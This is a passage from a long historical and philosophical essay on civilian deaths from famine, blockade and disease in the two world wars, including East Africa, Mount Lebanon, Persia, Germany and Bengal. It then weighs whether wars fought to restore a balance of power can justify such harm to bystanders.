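The most reliable death figures for the First World War are those for soldiers. The historian Antoine Prost, in 1914-1918-online's *War Losses* (2014), put military deaths at about 10 million. He trusted the civilian figures much less, because no office anywhere registered war-related civilian deaths. Published estimates of Ottoman civilian deaths alone range from 2 million to 4.2 million, and the higher one includes the Armenian genocide.

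In *The Hidden Victims* (2024), the economic historian Ó Gráda argues that an older estimate of about 35 million civilian deaths across the two wars is far too low. He puts civilian deaths at about 65 million, out of 100 million deaths in all, and thinks that famines caused by the wars may have killed 30 million people. If he is right, famine killed more people than any other single cause, and the older estimate missed many of its victims.

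### Carriers and villagers in East Africa

The longest campaign in Africa began in German East Africa, most of which is now mainland Tanzania. A small German-led army spent four years evading much larger British, Belgian and Portuguese forces. There were few roads or railways, and insect-borne diseases killed pack animals, so the armies relied on human carriers. Britain forced most of its carriers to serve, according to *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18* (Hay and Burke, 2025). Like colonial soldiers, the carriers fall somewhere between participants and bystanders, but the people in their home villages were bystanders.

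Historians have usually put African deaths in British service there at about 100,000. Hay and Burke traced this figure to a 1978 article by Geoffrey Hodges, who counted 42,476 men as dead although the records show only that they had died, deserted or gone missing.

Hay and Burke estimated how many of the missing had died. The main labour corps recruited 179,189 carriers in Kenya, of whom 27,794 deserted or went missing. Among the other 151,395, there were 25,891 deaths, or 17.1%. If the missing died at the same rate, that adds 4,753 deaths. Hay and Burke repeated this for other territories, added deaths among soldiers, from influenza and in units with poor records, and reached a total of 88,285. The true rate among the missing could be higher or lower, because deserters probably had a better chance of surviving than men who stayed if they were close to home, and a worse chance if they were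 far from it.

Very few carriers died in combat. Later, in *Deaths and Statistics*, Hay and Burke (2026) found a cause of death for 3,137 named carriers. Disease killed 3,066 of them, and combat killed 56. Dysentery was the most common cause, which contemporaries blamed on poor sanitation and contaminated food.

The armies also took food from the villages. *Food and Nutrition (Africa)* (Samson and Page, 2020, in 1914-1918-online) describes how this happened in Ugogo, a dry region in the middle of the German colony. German forces took cattle, grain and men, and the British did the same after they occupied the region. By December 1917 the Gogo people had supplied 35,000 tons of maize, and officials were collecting 4,300 cattle a month. Fewer people were left to plant, and then the rains failed. Families normally lived off their cattle in a drought, but the armies had taken many of them and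 the rest were dying for lack of pasture. The famine killed 30,000 of the region's 150,000 people, according to *Mtunya* (Maddox, 1990).

Ugogo was not unique. Paice (2014) writes that fighting made sowing and harvesting impossible in parts of the colony in 1916 and 1917. Joe Lunn's *War Losses (Africa)* (2015), in 1914-1918-online, gives 365,500 civilian deaths for East Africa as a whole, about half of his total for the continent. This estimate compares the population with what it would have been without the war, often without a reliable census, so it is best read as "hundreds of thousands".

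Lunn also argues that Germany would probably have lost its colonies even if nobody had fought in Africa, because their fate depended on the result in Europe. The German commander hoped to draw Allied troops away from Europe, but Paice thinks the campaign had no effect on the outcome there. If so, the fighting that caused these deaths did almost nothing to restore the balance of power.

### Mount Lebanon and Persia

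Mount Lebanon was a semi-autonomous district of the Ottoman Empire, and no army fought there during the famine. Graham Auman Pitts, writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2021, estimates that hunger and related diseases killed about 200,000 people in Beirut and Mount Lebanon, including more than a third of the mountain's population. Other estimates of the mountain's losses range from a fifth to a half of its population. *A Forgotten Front?* (2024), an article on the Mediterranean blockade, puts deaths in the wider region of Greater Syria at up to 500,000.

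Pitts attributes the high death rate to how the Lebanese earned their living. They grew mulberry trees for silkworms, sold silk to France and bought most of their staple food from elsewhere. Many families also depended on money from relatives in the Americas. The war and the Allied blockade stopped the silk trade and most of the money from abroad, so people lost their incomes just as food became scarce.

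Other causes made the famine worse. The Ottoman army conscripted farmers and requisitioned grain, and locusts destroyed crops in 1915. The Ottoman authorities also cordoned off the mountain to stop smuggling. Brand writes in *Famine Worlds* that the cordon made it nearly impossible for an ordinary family to bring in food legally. Merchants held grain back while prices rose.

Many Lebanese believed the Ottomans were starving them on purpose. Brand thinks they were wrong, though he calls the government's response a disaster in itself. Others blame the Allies. Pitts finds that nobody planned the famine, but that Britain and France refused to let aid through their blockade. He also argues that drought, locusts and conscription cannot account for all the deaths. Both sides controlled something the Lebanese needed, and neither put feeding them ahead of its war effort.

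Persia declared neutrality in 1914, but Russian, Ottoman and British armies fought on its territory. They bought or seized grain and pack animals, which made it harder to move what food remained. Drought followed, landowners hoarded grain, and famine lasted from 1917 to 1919.

Nobody has a reliable death toll for Persia, which was neutral in the war. The historian Mohammad Gholi Majd has claimed 8 to 10 million deaths, but this requires a pre-war population of about 20 million, and most historians think Persia had only 10 to 12 million people. Ervand Abrahamian puts the dead at up to 2 million, including victims of epidemics.

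### The blockade of Germany

Germany was a great power, so its civilians make a useful contrast. Before the war it imported a substantial part of its food and much of its fertiliser. Britain used its navy to stop German trade and pressed neutral countries not to pass goods on to Germany. German farms lost workers and horses to the army, and harvests fell.

The German government claimed that the blockade killed about 763,000 civilians, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Losses (Germany)*. Other estimates of German civilian deaths are as low as about 426,000. Prost thinks the blockade was probably a more important cause of the shortages than bad administration and the black market, but that nobody can separate the deaths each caused. Even the highest of these figures is just over 1% of Germany's population, far below the rates in Ugogo and Mount Lebanon.

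German men could vote for the parliament that approved war funding, but they could not choose the government. Most German adults were therefore parties to the war in the thin sense described earlier, and their children were bystanders.

It is also doubtful whether these deaths were collateral harm. International law allowed blockades, but the Allies extended theirs to all food, which *A Forgotten Front?* describes as a departure from the rules drafted in 1909. A government that stops food so that hungry civilians will weaken the enemy intends their hunger. The Allies also kept the blockade until Germany signed the peace treaty in June 1919, months after the fighting had ended, though they let some food in from March.

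### How much of the 1918 influenza belongs to the war

Estimates of deaths from the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 range from about 17 million to 100 million, and the most common figure is 50 million. Attributing even a third of those 50 million to the First World War would roughly double the war's death toll.

Prost leaves out civilian influenza deaths. He argues that people in the belligerent countries would have caught the virus anyway and died in the same numbers, as long as their medical situation remained normal. Influenza killed more than half a million people in the United States, far from the fighting.

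That condition did not hold in much of Africa. Samson and Page write that the virus moved along the armies' supply lines and reached people already weak from hunger. They estimate African deaths at 2 million or more. The war could have caused only part of these deaths, because the virus also killed enormous numbers of people in places without armies.

Death rates collected by Hay and Burke allow a rough test of whether the war made influenza deadlier. Influenza killed about 27 of every 1,000 non-European people in South Africa. In one part of German East Africa, a British official guessed that it had killed between 83 and 111 per 1,000. If people there would have died at the South African rate without the campaign, the war accounts for at least two thirds of those deaths. But the rate on the Kenyan coast was about 25 per 1,000, no higher than in South Africa, even though the war had put heavy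 demands on Kenya. The war probably made influenza deadlier in the worst-hit districts, but these numbers are too rough to show by how much.

Prost's rule may be too strict for soldiers. He excludes American soldiers who died of disease before leaving for Europe, because the army at home was well fed and well supplied. But about 30,000 men died of influenza in American training camps, and they were in crowded barracks only because of the war. The US Army lost about 38 men per 1,000 to influenza, several times the civilian rate. This influenza was unusually dangerous to young adults, which explains some of the gap, but crowding probably contributed too.

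It seems best to leave deaths from the influenza pandemic out of the war's total and to estimate them separately where armies had brought hunger or crowding. The estimate of 88,285 deaths in East Africa already includes about 9,600 from influenza, so adding a pandemic toll without first subtracting these would count them twice.

### India's entry into the war in 1939

The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, declared India to be at war on 3 September 1939. He had no legal duty to consult Indian politicians, because Britain treated a declaration of war by the king as binding on India.

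Some other parts of the empire could choose whether to fight. Canada entered the war a week after Britain, following a debate in its parliament. South Africa's parliament voted for war by 80 to 67, and Ireland stayed neutral. India had more people than all of these together, and its largest party, the Indian National Congress, had won elections and governed eight of the eleven provinces. The Congress provincial governments resigned in protest that autumn.

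Congress condemned German aggression and offered to cooperate if Britain promised independence, but Britain refused. About 2.5 million Indians volunteered for the army during the war, but the population as a whole never agreed to the war. India is the clearest case in either world war of a government committing a whole people to war without their consent.

The lack of consent mattered later because the British still made the decisions about shipping, defence and money. Bengal's elected provincial government managed much of the local food supply, but it could not order a ship to bring grain from Australia or stop the army from removing boats.

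### How a shortage becomes a famine

Famine often began with requisition, as it had in earlier wars. Farmers who expected to lose any surplus hid their grain and planted less, so people elsewhere who used to buy it also went hungry.

A blockade does the most damage where people buy their food with money from exports, as in Mount Lebanon. An occupying army can also impose a blockade on land. In late 1944 the Germans punished a Dutch rail strike by stopping food transport into the western Netherlands. According to a VoxEU survey of the famines of the Second World War, this quickly turned an adequate food supply into a famine that killed 15,000 to 25,000 people.

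Armies also removed or destroyed whatever an invader might use. In Bengal in 1942 the British feared a Japanese invasion from Burma, so officials bought up rice in coastal districts and removed or destroyed about 46,000 of the 66,500 larger boats registered there. These boats had carried rice to market and farmers to fields across the rivers, and fishermen had used them to make a living.

Ships could bring relief such as wheat to hungry colonies, but armies needed the same space for equipment such as tanks. Governments decided which cargoes to send first.

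Prices then determined who starved. Governments paid for the war partly by printing money, and the number of rupees in circulation in India more than tripled between 1939 and 1943. Soldiers and munitions workers received rations or higher wages, but farm labourers got neither, and rice soon cost more than they could earn.

The economist Amartya Sen, who had seen the Bengal famine as a child, built a theory of famine around this last step. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people starve when they lose their "entitlement" to food, meaning their ability to grow it, buy it, work for it or receive it as aid. This can happen even when there is enough food in total.

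Suppose 100 families each need 7 kg of rice a week, and 700 kg reach the market. Half of the families have war jobs, and their wages rise so much that each buys 9 kg, some of it to store. They take 450 kg, which leaves 250 kg for the other 50 families, or 5 kg each. The poorer families are now hungry, although the total supply has not changed. If the supply then falls by 5%, to 665 kg, and the richer families keep buying as before, the poorer ones get only 4.3 kg each, which is 14% less than they were getting.

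### What caused the Bengal famine

The official inquiry of 1945 put deaths in the Bengal famine at about 1.5 million, and Sen put them at about 3 million. VoxEU gives a best guess of 2.1 million, about 3% of Bengal's population. The price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. Landless labourers and fishermen were among the worst hit. Historians agree on most of this, but not on how much of the price rise came from a bad harvest, the market or government policy.

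The harvest was certainly poor in places. A cyclone struck the coast in October 1942, a fungus damaged the main rice crop, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. Sen argued that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was still only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above 1941, when there was no famine. His critics say the official crop figures were unreliable. The agricultural historian Mark Tauger found that yields had collapsed at two rice research stations, though two stations may not represent a province of 60 million people.

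Another explanation is that traders and richer families hoarded rice and drove up the price. Bell and de Waal, in the World Peace Foundation's *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914-1945*, blame the British partly for failing to prevent speculative hoarding. But officials searched for hoards in 1943 and found almost nothing. VoxEU treats this as perhaps the best evidence that food really was short, and calls the Bengal famine a war famine. The searches could have missed small amounts of rice that families had hidden, but it is hard to believe they missed enough to feed millions.

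Brand reports that speculators in Lebanon released grain they had held for years as soon as the war ended, and food prices collapsed. Hoarding therefore seems to explain more of the Lebanese famine than of the Bengal one, although Lebanese prices would have fallen anyway once people expected imports.

Critics of British policy point first to the removal of boats and rice, then to the response to the shortage. Officials gave priority to feeding Calcutta and its war industries. Other Indian provinces restricted grain exports, and the central government was slow to overrule them. The authorities never formally declared a famine; a declaration would have obliged them to start relief under existing rules.

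In the summer of 1943 the government of India asked London for 500,000 tons of grain by the end of the year, and the War Cabinet at first offered only a fraction of that. Winston Churchill's defenders point out that German submarines had sunk many ships and that the Allies were invading Italy. They add that Bengal's own ministers had publicly insisted there was enough food. Larger shipments arrived later, about a million tons by the end of 1944, but by then most of the victims were dead or beyond help.

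The official inquiry estimated that Bengal was short of about three weeks' supply of rice. At roughly half a kilogram a day for 60 million people, that is around 600,000 tons, close to what India was asking London to send for the whole country. Imports on that scale could have covered a shortage of that size if they had come early and reached people who could not pay. If Tauger is right about the harvest, the shortage was larger and imports alone might not have been enough. Most plausibly, there was a real shortage, war policies made it worse, and the government was slow to relieve it. Sen's theory explains which people died, even if he underestimated the shortage.

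### Vietnam, Java, Greece and Henan

The Soviet Union was the only major belligerent to suffer mass starvation in the Second World War, according to VoxEU. Britain and Germany kept food consumption at about 3,000 calories per person a day, Germany partly by taking food from the countries it occupied. The table gives the range of deaths in five famines elsewhere.

| Famine | Deaths | Who controlled food and shipping |
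|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1943–44 | 1.5–3 million | Britain and the provincial government |
| Northern Vietnam, 1944–45 | 0.4–2 million | France under Japanese occupation, then Japan |
| Java, 1943–45 | 1.3–2.4 million | Japan |
| Greece, from 1941 | 250,000–300,000 | Germany, Italy and Bulgaria on land, Britain at sea |
| Henan, 1942–43 | 2–3 million | China's Nationalist government and Japan |

In northern Vietnam, French officials made farmers deliver fixed amounts of rice at prices far below the market, while some land had to be planted with fibre and oil crops for Japan. Storms damaged the autumn harvest of 1944. Southern Vietnam still had rice, but American bombing had wrecked the railways and made coastal shipping dangerous. The authorities kept demanding rice from northern farmers and did too little to move southern rice north. The World Peace Foundation blames the French for the famine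 that followed, but Japan overthrew the French administration in the middle of it, in March 1945, and shares the responsibility.

In Java the Japanese army also made farmers sell rice at low fixed prices and took large numbers of men away as forced labourers. It restricted trade between districts, so a district with a surplus could not easily supply one with a shortage. Japan controlled the ships and had too few of them, so outside help was unlikely even if the army had wanted it.

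The Greek famine followed the German-led invasion of 1941. Greece imported much of its food, and the occupiers seized cattle around Athens while the British navy blockaded the country. Ó Gráda, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Hidden Victims* (2024), thinks the death rate from famine was probably higher there than anywhere in Europe except the Soviet Union and Poland. Britain argued that the occupiers had a duty to feed the country, but they did not. Bulgaria held the grain lands of the north-east and kept the grain. In 1942 Britain relaxed the blockade, and neutral Swedish ships began bringing in food. The shipments came after the worst winter, but they helped, and they show that a blockade could allow exceptions for civilians.

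Drought ruined the 1942 harvests in the Chinese province of Henan, where the Nationalist government and Japan each held part of the territory. The Nationalists kept collecting taxes in grain to feed their troops, sent relief late and censored reports of the famine. Fighting had cut railways that might have brought in grain. In 1938 the Nationalists had broken the dikes of the Yellow River to stop a Japanese advance, which flooded farmland and drowned or displaced huge numbers of people. During the famine, 2 to 3 million people fled Henan, so some estimates of the death toll may count refugees as dead.

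VoxEU's figures for these five famines add up to between 6.7 and 7.8 million deaths. Even the lower total is more than two fifths of the older estimate of 15 million soldiers killed in the whole war. These figures strongly support premise 3, that such wars kill many bystanders. But the powers resisting Germany and Japan do not bear all the blame. Japan's occupation did much to cause the famines in Java and Vietnam, and Henan was a war zone because Japan had invaded China.

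### Deliberate mass murder

Germany and its collaborators murdered about 6 million Jews. The historian Piesing quotes calls the Holocaust "a deliberate state project of annihilation", rather than a result of battle or famine. The victims were targets, so their deaths do not belong in an estimate of collateral harm.

Including the Holocaust would also distort the argument about the balance of power, because it would blame the murder of the Jews on the effort to restore the balance. Germany murdered them while trying to overturn the balance, and the coalition that defeated Germany stopped the killing.

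Wartime deaths from hunger can be murder or collateral harm. In the First World War, the Ottoman government killed many Armenians by driving them into the desert, where they died of hunger and thirst. In the Second, Nazi planners expected to starve 30 million people in order to take Soviet grain. They never carried out the full plan, but VoxEU attributes about 4 million deaths to brutal requisitioning in the occupied areas, and about 7 million to starvation there when Soviet prisoners of war are included. Most of these deaths belong with deliberate killing because the planners knew that millions would starve and wanted many of them gone, although some of the soldiers who took the grain may only have wanted to eat.

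## Whether restoring a balance can justify harm to bystanders

A war can kill millions of bystanders and still be better than letting a conqueror win. The usual defence of fighting to restore a balance makes three claims:

- Domination by one power would be worse than the war.
- Nothing short of war can prevent it.
- The harm the war does is in proportion to the good it achieves.

The last claim is more demanding than the first, although the two look alike. A war that killed 9 million bystanders to save 10 million people would leave more people alive than submitting would. Most philosophers would still think it wrong, because killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save someone.

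### When governments may fight a rising power

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1625) rejected the simplest argument for such wars, that a neighbour's growing power is reason enough to attack it. In *Defense of Person and Property*, he accepted that such an attack might be expedient but denied that it could be just. He thought a just war required an injury, either done or threatened, and that the mere possibility of a future attack wasn't a threat. In his view, nobody can have complete security, so a state that fears a distant danger should trust in providence and its own defences. He did think governments could arm themselves on suspicion alone.

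Vattel agreed that power alone gives no right to attack and that there must also be a will to oppress, but he required less evidence of that will. In *Of War*, he argued that once a state has shown itself unjust or eager to dominate others, its neighbours may demand guarantees when it is about to gain much more power, and may fight if it hesitates to give them. Their right to act depends on the probability of the danger multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of conquest can justify more than a 90% chance of losing a minor trading right. He compared the threatened state to a traveller in a forest who sees a stranger aim a musket at him and need not wait for the shot.

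Conquest is such a great evil that, under this rule, even a small chance of it can seem to justify war. In Vattel's own example, the powers fought to keep Louis XIV's grandson off the Spanish throne. The grandson took it anyway, and Vattel concluded that the powers had been too suspicious, though he thought they would have been right to fight if Louis himself had inherited Spain. Levy's data put battle deaths in that war at more than 1.2 million, although his totals for this period probably run high. The rule also leaves out harm to bystanders, since it considers only the danger to the state that is deciding.

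Vattel thought weaker states usually had remedies other than war. They could form alliances, favour one another in trade, mediate in the strong state's quarrels and help anyone it attacked. He also doubted that any state had ever grown much stronger without wronging somebody, so a rising state's neighbours would normally soon have an ordinary just cause for war. A coalition that waits for the first real injury can satisfy both Vattel and Grotius, but it may form too late.

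The claim that only war could restore the balance is strongest for 1939. Hitler had broken the Munich agreement within six months of signing it, so another agreement offered little protection. The claim is weaker for 1701 because governments had recently negotiated two treaties to divide the Spanish inheritance.

### Kant and Bright on what such wars cost

Immanuel Kant thought the balance of power could never bring lasting peace. In *On the Common Saying* (1793), he compared it to a house in Swift whose builder had balanced it so perfectly that it collapsed when a sparrow landed on it. He wanted states to submit to public laws backed by power. Bull could have accepted the criticism, since he valued the balance for preserving states.

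Kant also objected that a ruler loses nothing by war because the people bear the burden. He concluded that the people should decide whether to fight. Fearon makes much the same point about leaders who escape the losses of war, but Kant's remedy protects only people who have a vote. The Gogo lost their herds in the East African campaign, and British voters would not have shared that loss even if they had controlled every decision about the campaign.

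Kant was not a pacifist, and the political theorist Susan Meld Shell argues that he was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than readers often suppose. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he was more permissive than Grotius, accepting that a neighbour's alarming growth in power can give a state the right to strike first as long as no common law binds states.

In a speech at Birmingham in 1858, the British politician John Bright attacked the record of these wars. He estimated that Britain had spent £2,000 million since the revolution of 1688 on "the liberties of Europe" and the balance of power, and he could see no benefit. He thought Europe was no freer and that France and Spain would never have united anyway. At home, he argued, the wars had left debt, heavy taxes and poverty, and had delayed political reform by a generation. He thought they mainly benefited the landed families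 who filled the offices that war created, so he called the policy "a gigantic system of out-door relief for the aristocracy". Outdoor relief was the aid that paupers received outside the workhouse.

In January 1865, after Britain had stayed out of wars in Italy and Denmark, Bright told another Birmingham audience that the theory of the balance was nearly dead and that hundreds of thousands of English lives had been sacrificed to it. The Spectator's *News of the Week* took him to be rejecting the idea that England had any duty to prevent unjust invasion on the Continent. That was a fair worry, although the introduction to *Bright's Speeches on War* (1907) notes that he judged wars on their merits rather than condemning them all.

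Bright counted the losses from the wars but largely assumed that the wars had prevented nothing, which is hard to believe of the war against Napoleon. He also focused mostly on Britain. In the 1858 speech he condemned British conquest in India and the wars against China, but the losses he attributed to the balance of power were English lives and taxes.

### Proportionality and double effect

Modern just war theory applies proportionality twice, to the decision to go to war and to each act within the war. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Hurka separates proportionality from the requirement that war be a last resort. A war that would kill a million people to recover a small island is disproportionate, even if the state has no other way to recover it. A war that would kill a few hundred people to stop a massacre is proportionate, but it isn't a last resort if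 a threat would also work. Hurka also argues that the harms a war causes weigh more than equal benefits it produces.

Proportionality alone could permit a massacre if the totals came out right. The doctrine of double effect is meant to rule that out. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. It permits an act with a foreseen harmful effect only if four conditions hold:

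- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person acting intends the good effect and not the harm.
- The harm is not the means to the good effect.
- The good effect is important enough to outweigh the harm.

One way to apply the third condition is to ask whether the plan would have worked if nobody had suffered. The bombardment of Copenhagen fails this test, and so does the First World War blockade of Germany, so far as it relied on civilians' hunger. The removal of boats from coastal Bengal passes, because it would have hindered a Japanese landing just as much if no fisherman had gone hungry.

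Requisition is harder to classify. An army that takes a village's grain gains nothing when the villagers starve, so on the usual reading their deaths are a side effect. In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a stricter reading, on which it is especially hard to justify deliberately using people or their property for a purpose that foreseeably harms them. On that view, an army that lives off peasants' food needs a stronger justification than one whose shells miss a fortress and hit nearby houses. This seems right, because the first army benefits from the peasants and their grain, while the second would lose nothing if no one lived near the fortress.

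The political theorist Michael Walzer added that soldiers must try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some risk to themselves to do it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes this as the dominant view, although its supporters disagree about how much risk soldiers must accept. Its opponents would let soldiers shift risk onto enemy or neutral civilians to avoid a greater risk to themselves. An army that lives on requisitioned food shifts its risk of hunger onto the villagers whose food it takes. By Walzer's standard, it should march more slowly, carry more food or eat less before it takes theirs.

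Some critics reject double effect altogether. In *Failures of Just War Theory* (2004), the philosopher Frances Kamm argues that it is sometimes permissible to intend harm to civilians, and that a lack of intention does not by itself justify killing them. In *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (2023), Trumbull argues that people keep their right to life unless they do something morally relevant to forfeit it. On this view, collateral harm is justified only if the civilians harmed are not innocent. Bystanders, in the sense used here, have usually done nothing to forfeit that right. If Trumbull is right, almost no general war could be just, even a war to stop a genocide, because any army fighting one would foreseeably kill some innocent people.

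Many philosophers avoid that conclusion by treating such killing as a lesser evil. On this view the bystander keeps her right to life, but a government may override it to prevent a far greater harm. Nearly everyone agrees that a person under attack may not save her life by an act that also kills five bystanders. There is no agreed figure for how much greater the prevented harm must be when millions of lives are at stake.

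Walzer allowed one further exception. In a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's position in 1940, he thought a government might attack civilians deliberately if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, denies that an emergency can override civilians' protection. Palmerston's defence of the attack on Copenhagen gives some reason to side with Bellamy, since it used a similar argument from self-preservation and relied partly on false reports.

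### Whether neutrals and colonial subjects count

When weighing a war's harms against its benefits, just war theorists traditionally leave out the deaths of an aggressor's soldiers, because those soldiers have made themselves liable to attack. That reasoning does not justify leaving out harm to neutrals or colonial subjects. Kamm suggests that soldiers should give harm to neutral civilians more weight than harm to their own country's civilians, who stand to gain from victory.

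Colonial subjects have a further claim. A government may be entitled to put its own people first, but Britain took Indians to war as its subjects, so it could not justly treat them as foreigners when it shared out ships and grain.

Appealing to an agreement about the rules of war does not help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists explain these rules by an actual or hypothetical contract among states or their citizens. Indians and Tanganyikans could not have been parties to an actual contract, since they had no state of their own to sign it. They might be parties to a hypothetical one, but then its terms would have to be ones they could reasonably accept.

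The proportionality rule in the modern law of war requires a commander to compare the civilian deaths expected from each attack, whatever the victims' nationality, with the attack's military advantage. Buying up rice or sending a ship elsewhere is not an attack, so the rule would not cover most of the deaths in Bengal. A government has to consider such deaths when it decides whether to fight, and again when it decides how to feed people during the war.

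McMahan (2014) sets out an argument that only goods belonging to the just cause can count in a war's favour. On this argument, stopping a conqueror counts, but Indian independence in 1947 cannot help to justify the deaths of 1943. Although the war probably brought independence sooner, Britain was not fighting for it.

### What submission would have brought in 1941

The net toll of restoring a balance is the number of deaths in the war minus the number that submission would have caused. Historians can estimate the war deaths at least roughly. The number of deaths under submission depends on what the conqueror would have done, and German planners left unusually clear evidence of that.

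Herbert Backe, a senior official in the German food ministry, devised what historians call the Hunger Plan in early 1941. Russia had exported grain before 1914, and Backe reasoned that the surplus had disappeared because the Soviet population had since grown by about 30 million, mostly in the cities. He proposed to cut the northern forests and industrial cities off from the southern grain lands and send the grain to the German army and to Germany. According to official guidelines that May, tens of millions of people in the region would become superfluous and would have to die or move to Siberia.

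The SS had a longer-term scheme, the General Plan East, to settle Germans on the conquered land. An official who commented on it in April 1942 understood that it would remove 31 million people over about thirty years, including more than 80% of Poles, and thought the true number would have to be higher. Many of them would have died on the way or soon after arriving.

The Germans never had enough troops to seal off every city, and they soon wanted workers as well as grain. But they did besiege Leningrad, where at least 800,000 civilians died, and they let enormous numbers of Soviet prisoners of war starve. If the Soviet Union had submitted, the planners could have done as they wished.

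A rough calculation shows how strong the case for fighting was. If Germany planned to starve 30 million people and starved about 7 million, as VoxEU estimates, its defeat may have saved up to 23 million. The five famines outside the Soviet Union killed at most 7.8 million by VoxEU's figures. Resistance did not cause all of those deaths, but even if it had, fighting could be expected to save more people than the famines killed if Germany had more than about a one in three chance of completing the plan. If deaths caused by the war count double, in the spirit of Hurka's argument, that threshold rises to about two in three. For Bengal alone, where 2.1 million people died, the threshold is only 9%, or 18% with double weight.

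These figures leave out soldiers and the civilians who died in the fighting in Europe, which makes the case for war look stronger than it was. They also leave out the Jews a victorious Germany would have gone on to murder and the people it would have expelled, and counting them would strengthen the case.

British resistance also contributed to the Hunger Plan, because the blockade had cut Germany off from overseas grain. If Britain had made peace in 1940, Germany would have had less need of Soviet food. But Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s, and the settlement scheme did not depend on the blockade. Peace in the west would have let him pursue that scheme on a single front.

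### Why 1914 is harder to defend

Nobody has found comparable plans for 1914. That September the German chancellor's office drafted a list of war aims that would have weakened France, made Belgium a vassal state, pushed Russia back and bound central Europe in a German-led customs union. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany had sought domination. His critics replied that officials had drawn up the list only after the war began. In *The Pity of War* (1998), Niall Ferguson argued that Britain should have stayed out, because it could have lived with a Continent under German leadership.

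German rule could be brutal. German soldiers killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, and Germany later deported Belgians for forced labour. In Africa before the war, Germany had committed genocide against the Herero and Nama, and put down a rising in German East Africa by destroying crops, causing a famine that killed at least 75,000 people. But none of this suggests that a German victory would have killed anywhere near as many civilians as the 6 to 10 million who died in the war.

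Belgium and France had a better case than Britain, because German armies were invading them. In Britain's defence, few people in August 1914 expected four years of war, and a government can only weigh what it can foresee. That excuse gets weaker as a war goes on. By December 1916, when Germany offered talks and President Wilson asked both sides for their terms, every government knew roughly how much death and destruction another year would bring. McMahan, in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, argues that even a country defending itself may have to give up some of its just goals if pursuing them risks disproportionate harm. By that standard, both the Allies and Germany needed a new justification for fighting on in 1917.

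The East African campaign is hard to defend even if the war in Europe was just, because it probably had no effect on that war's outcome. A just war does not justify every harm a government does while fighting it. Britain could be right to fight Germany and Japan in 1943 and still be wrong to refuse Bengal ships it could have spared.

### Saving some peoples and killing others

The Second World War saved eastern Europeans from starvation and expulsion, while more than a million people starved in Bengal. Subtracting the deaths from the lives saved assumes that a benefit to one group can make up for harm to another. People often accept a risk or a loss for their own later good, but most of the Bengalis who starved gained nothing from the war.

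Bengal had a stake in the result, because a Japanese conquest might have brought famine there too, as it did in Java. This makes Bengal a less clear case of harm to bystanders than Ugogo or Mount Lebanon. It supports defending India, but does little to explain why landless labourers and fishermen should have suffered so much of the harm.

Another answer appeals to what people would choose if they did not know where they would be born. Suppose that a population of 100 million would suffer 23 million deaths if the powers submit, and another of 60 million would suffer 2 million deaths if the powers fight. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these 160 million people would choose for the powers to fight, because their risk of death would be just over 1%, compared with 14% if the powers submitted.

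The argument would be more persuasive if chance decided who was put in danger in real wars. In practice, governments put the burden on people who could not refuse it, and a colonial subject who bore it in 1914 could expect to bear it again in 1939. Someone choosing without knowing her place would also insist on relief for the unlucky. Britain ended the Second World War owing India about £1,300 million for goods and services, but this was a debt between governments and did nothing for the families of labourers who had starved.

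### Whether earlier resistance would have cost less

Defenders of balancing often reply that the worst harm came from waiting. Vattel thought the powers should have combined against the Habsburg emperor Charles V as soon as he gave them cause. In 1936 Germany had few troops in the Rhineland, and France alone could probably have driven them out. If that had brought Hitler down, or even made him more cautious, tens of millions of people might have lived.

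Early war is dangerous as a general policy, however. Suppose that ten states grow strong over two centuries, and that one of them would become a conqueror whom the others could stop only in a war that killed 20 million people. Ten early wars that killed 500,000 people each would kill 5 million in total, a quarter as many. But if each early war had a one in ten chance of growing into a general war that killed 20 million, the expected toll would be 2.45 million per war, or 24.5 million in total. Nine of the ten wars would also be against states that would never have become conquerors.

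A habit of early resistance can also help bring about the general war it is supposed to prevent, as the German fear of Russia in 1914 suggests.

The case for French force in the Rhineland in 1936 did not depend on a right to fight for the balance of power. Germany had broken a treaty it had freely signed at Locarno in 1925, so France had an injury to answer and arguably a just cause even by Grotius's standard. Alliances and guarantees do not depend on such a right either, and states can form them without proof of what a rising power intends. Governments mostly failed to use these options because each left it to others to confront the threat.

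By September 1939 only war would stop Hitler, partly because of choices Britain and France had made. Indian villagers had no part in those choices, so Britain had all the more reason to protect them from the harm the war caused by sending grain early, even if this meant some delay to its own campaigns.

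## Nuclear weapons and the harm a general war would now do to countries outside it

Every general war described so far began before any state had nuclear weapons. A common reply to the historical argument is that the pattern ended in 1945 because a general war would now ruin the powers that fought it, so they will settle instead. Fear of their own ruin may well make the powers fight less often, but it protects bystanders only as long as it prevents war.

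### Deterrence and its weak points

In the early Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to build enough nuclear weapons to discourage the other from striking first by threatening catastrophic retaliation. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, defines deterrence this way.

The earlier bargaining example shows why this should work. If each power would lose 1,000 instead of 10 by fighting over the prize of 100, each would prefer any split to war, even one that left it with nothing. A declining power also has no reason to fight early, because nothing its rival could later demand would be as bad as the war.

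Nuclear-armed states have mostly avoided war with each other since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin and Cuba without going to war. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but they kept the fighting small.

A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can instead threaten a risk of war by entering a crisis that neither side fully controls. The other side backs down because the crisis might escalate. If he was right, deterrence in a crisis depends on a real chance of a war that nobody has chosen.

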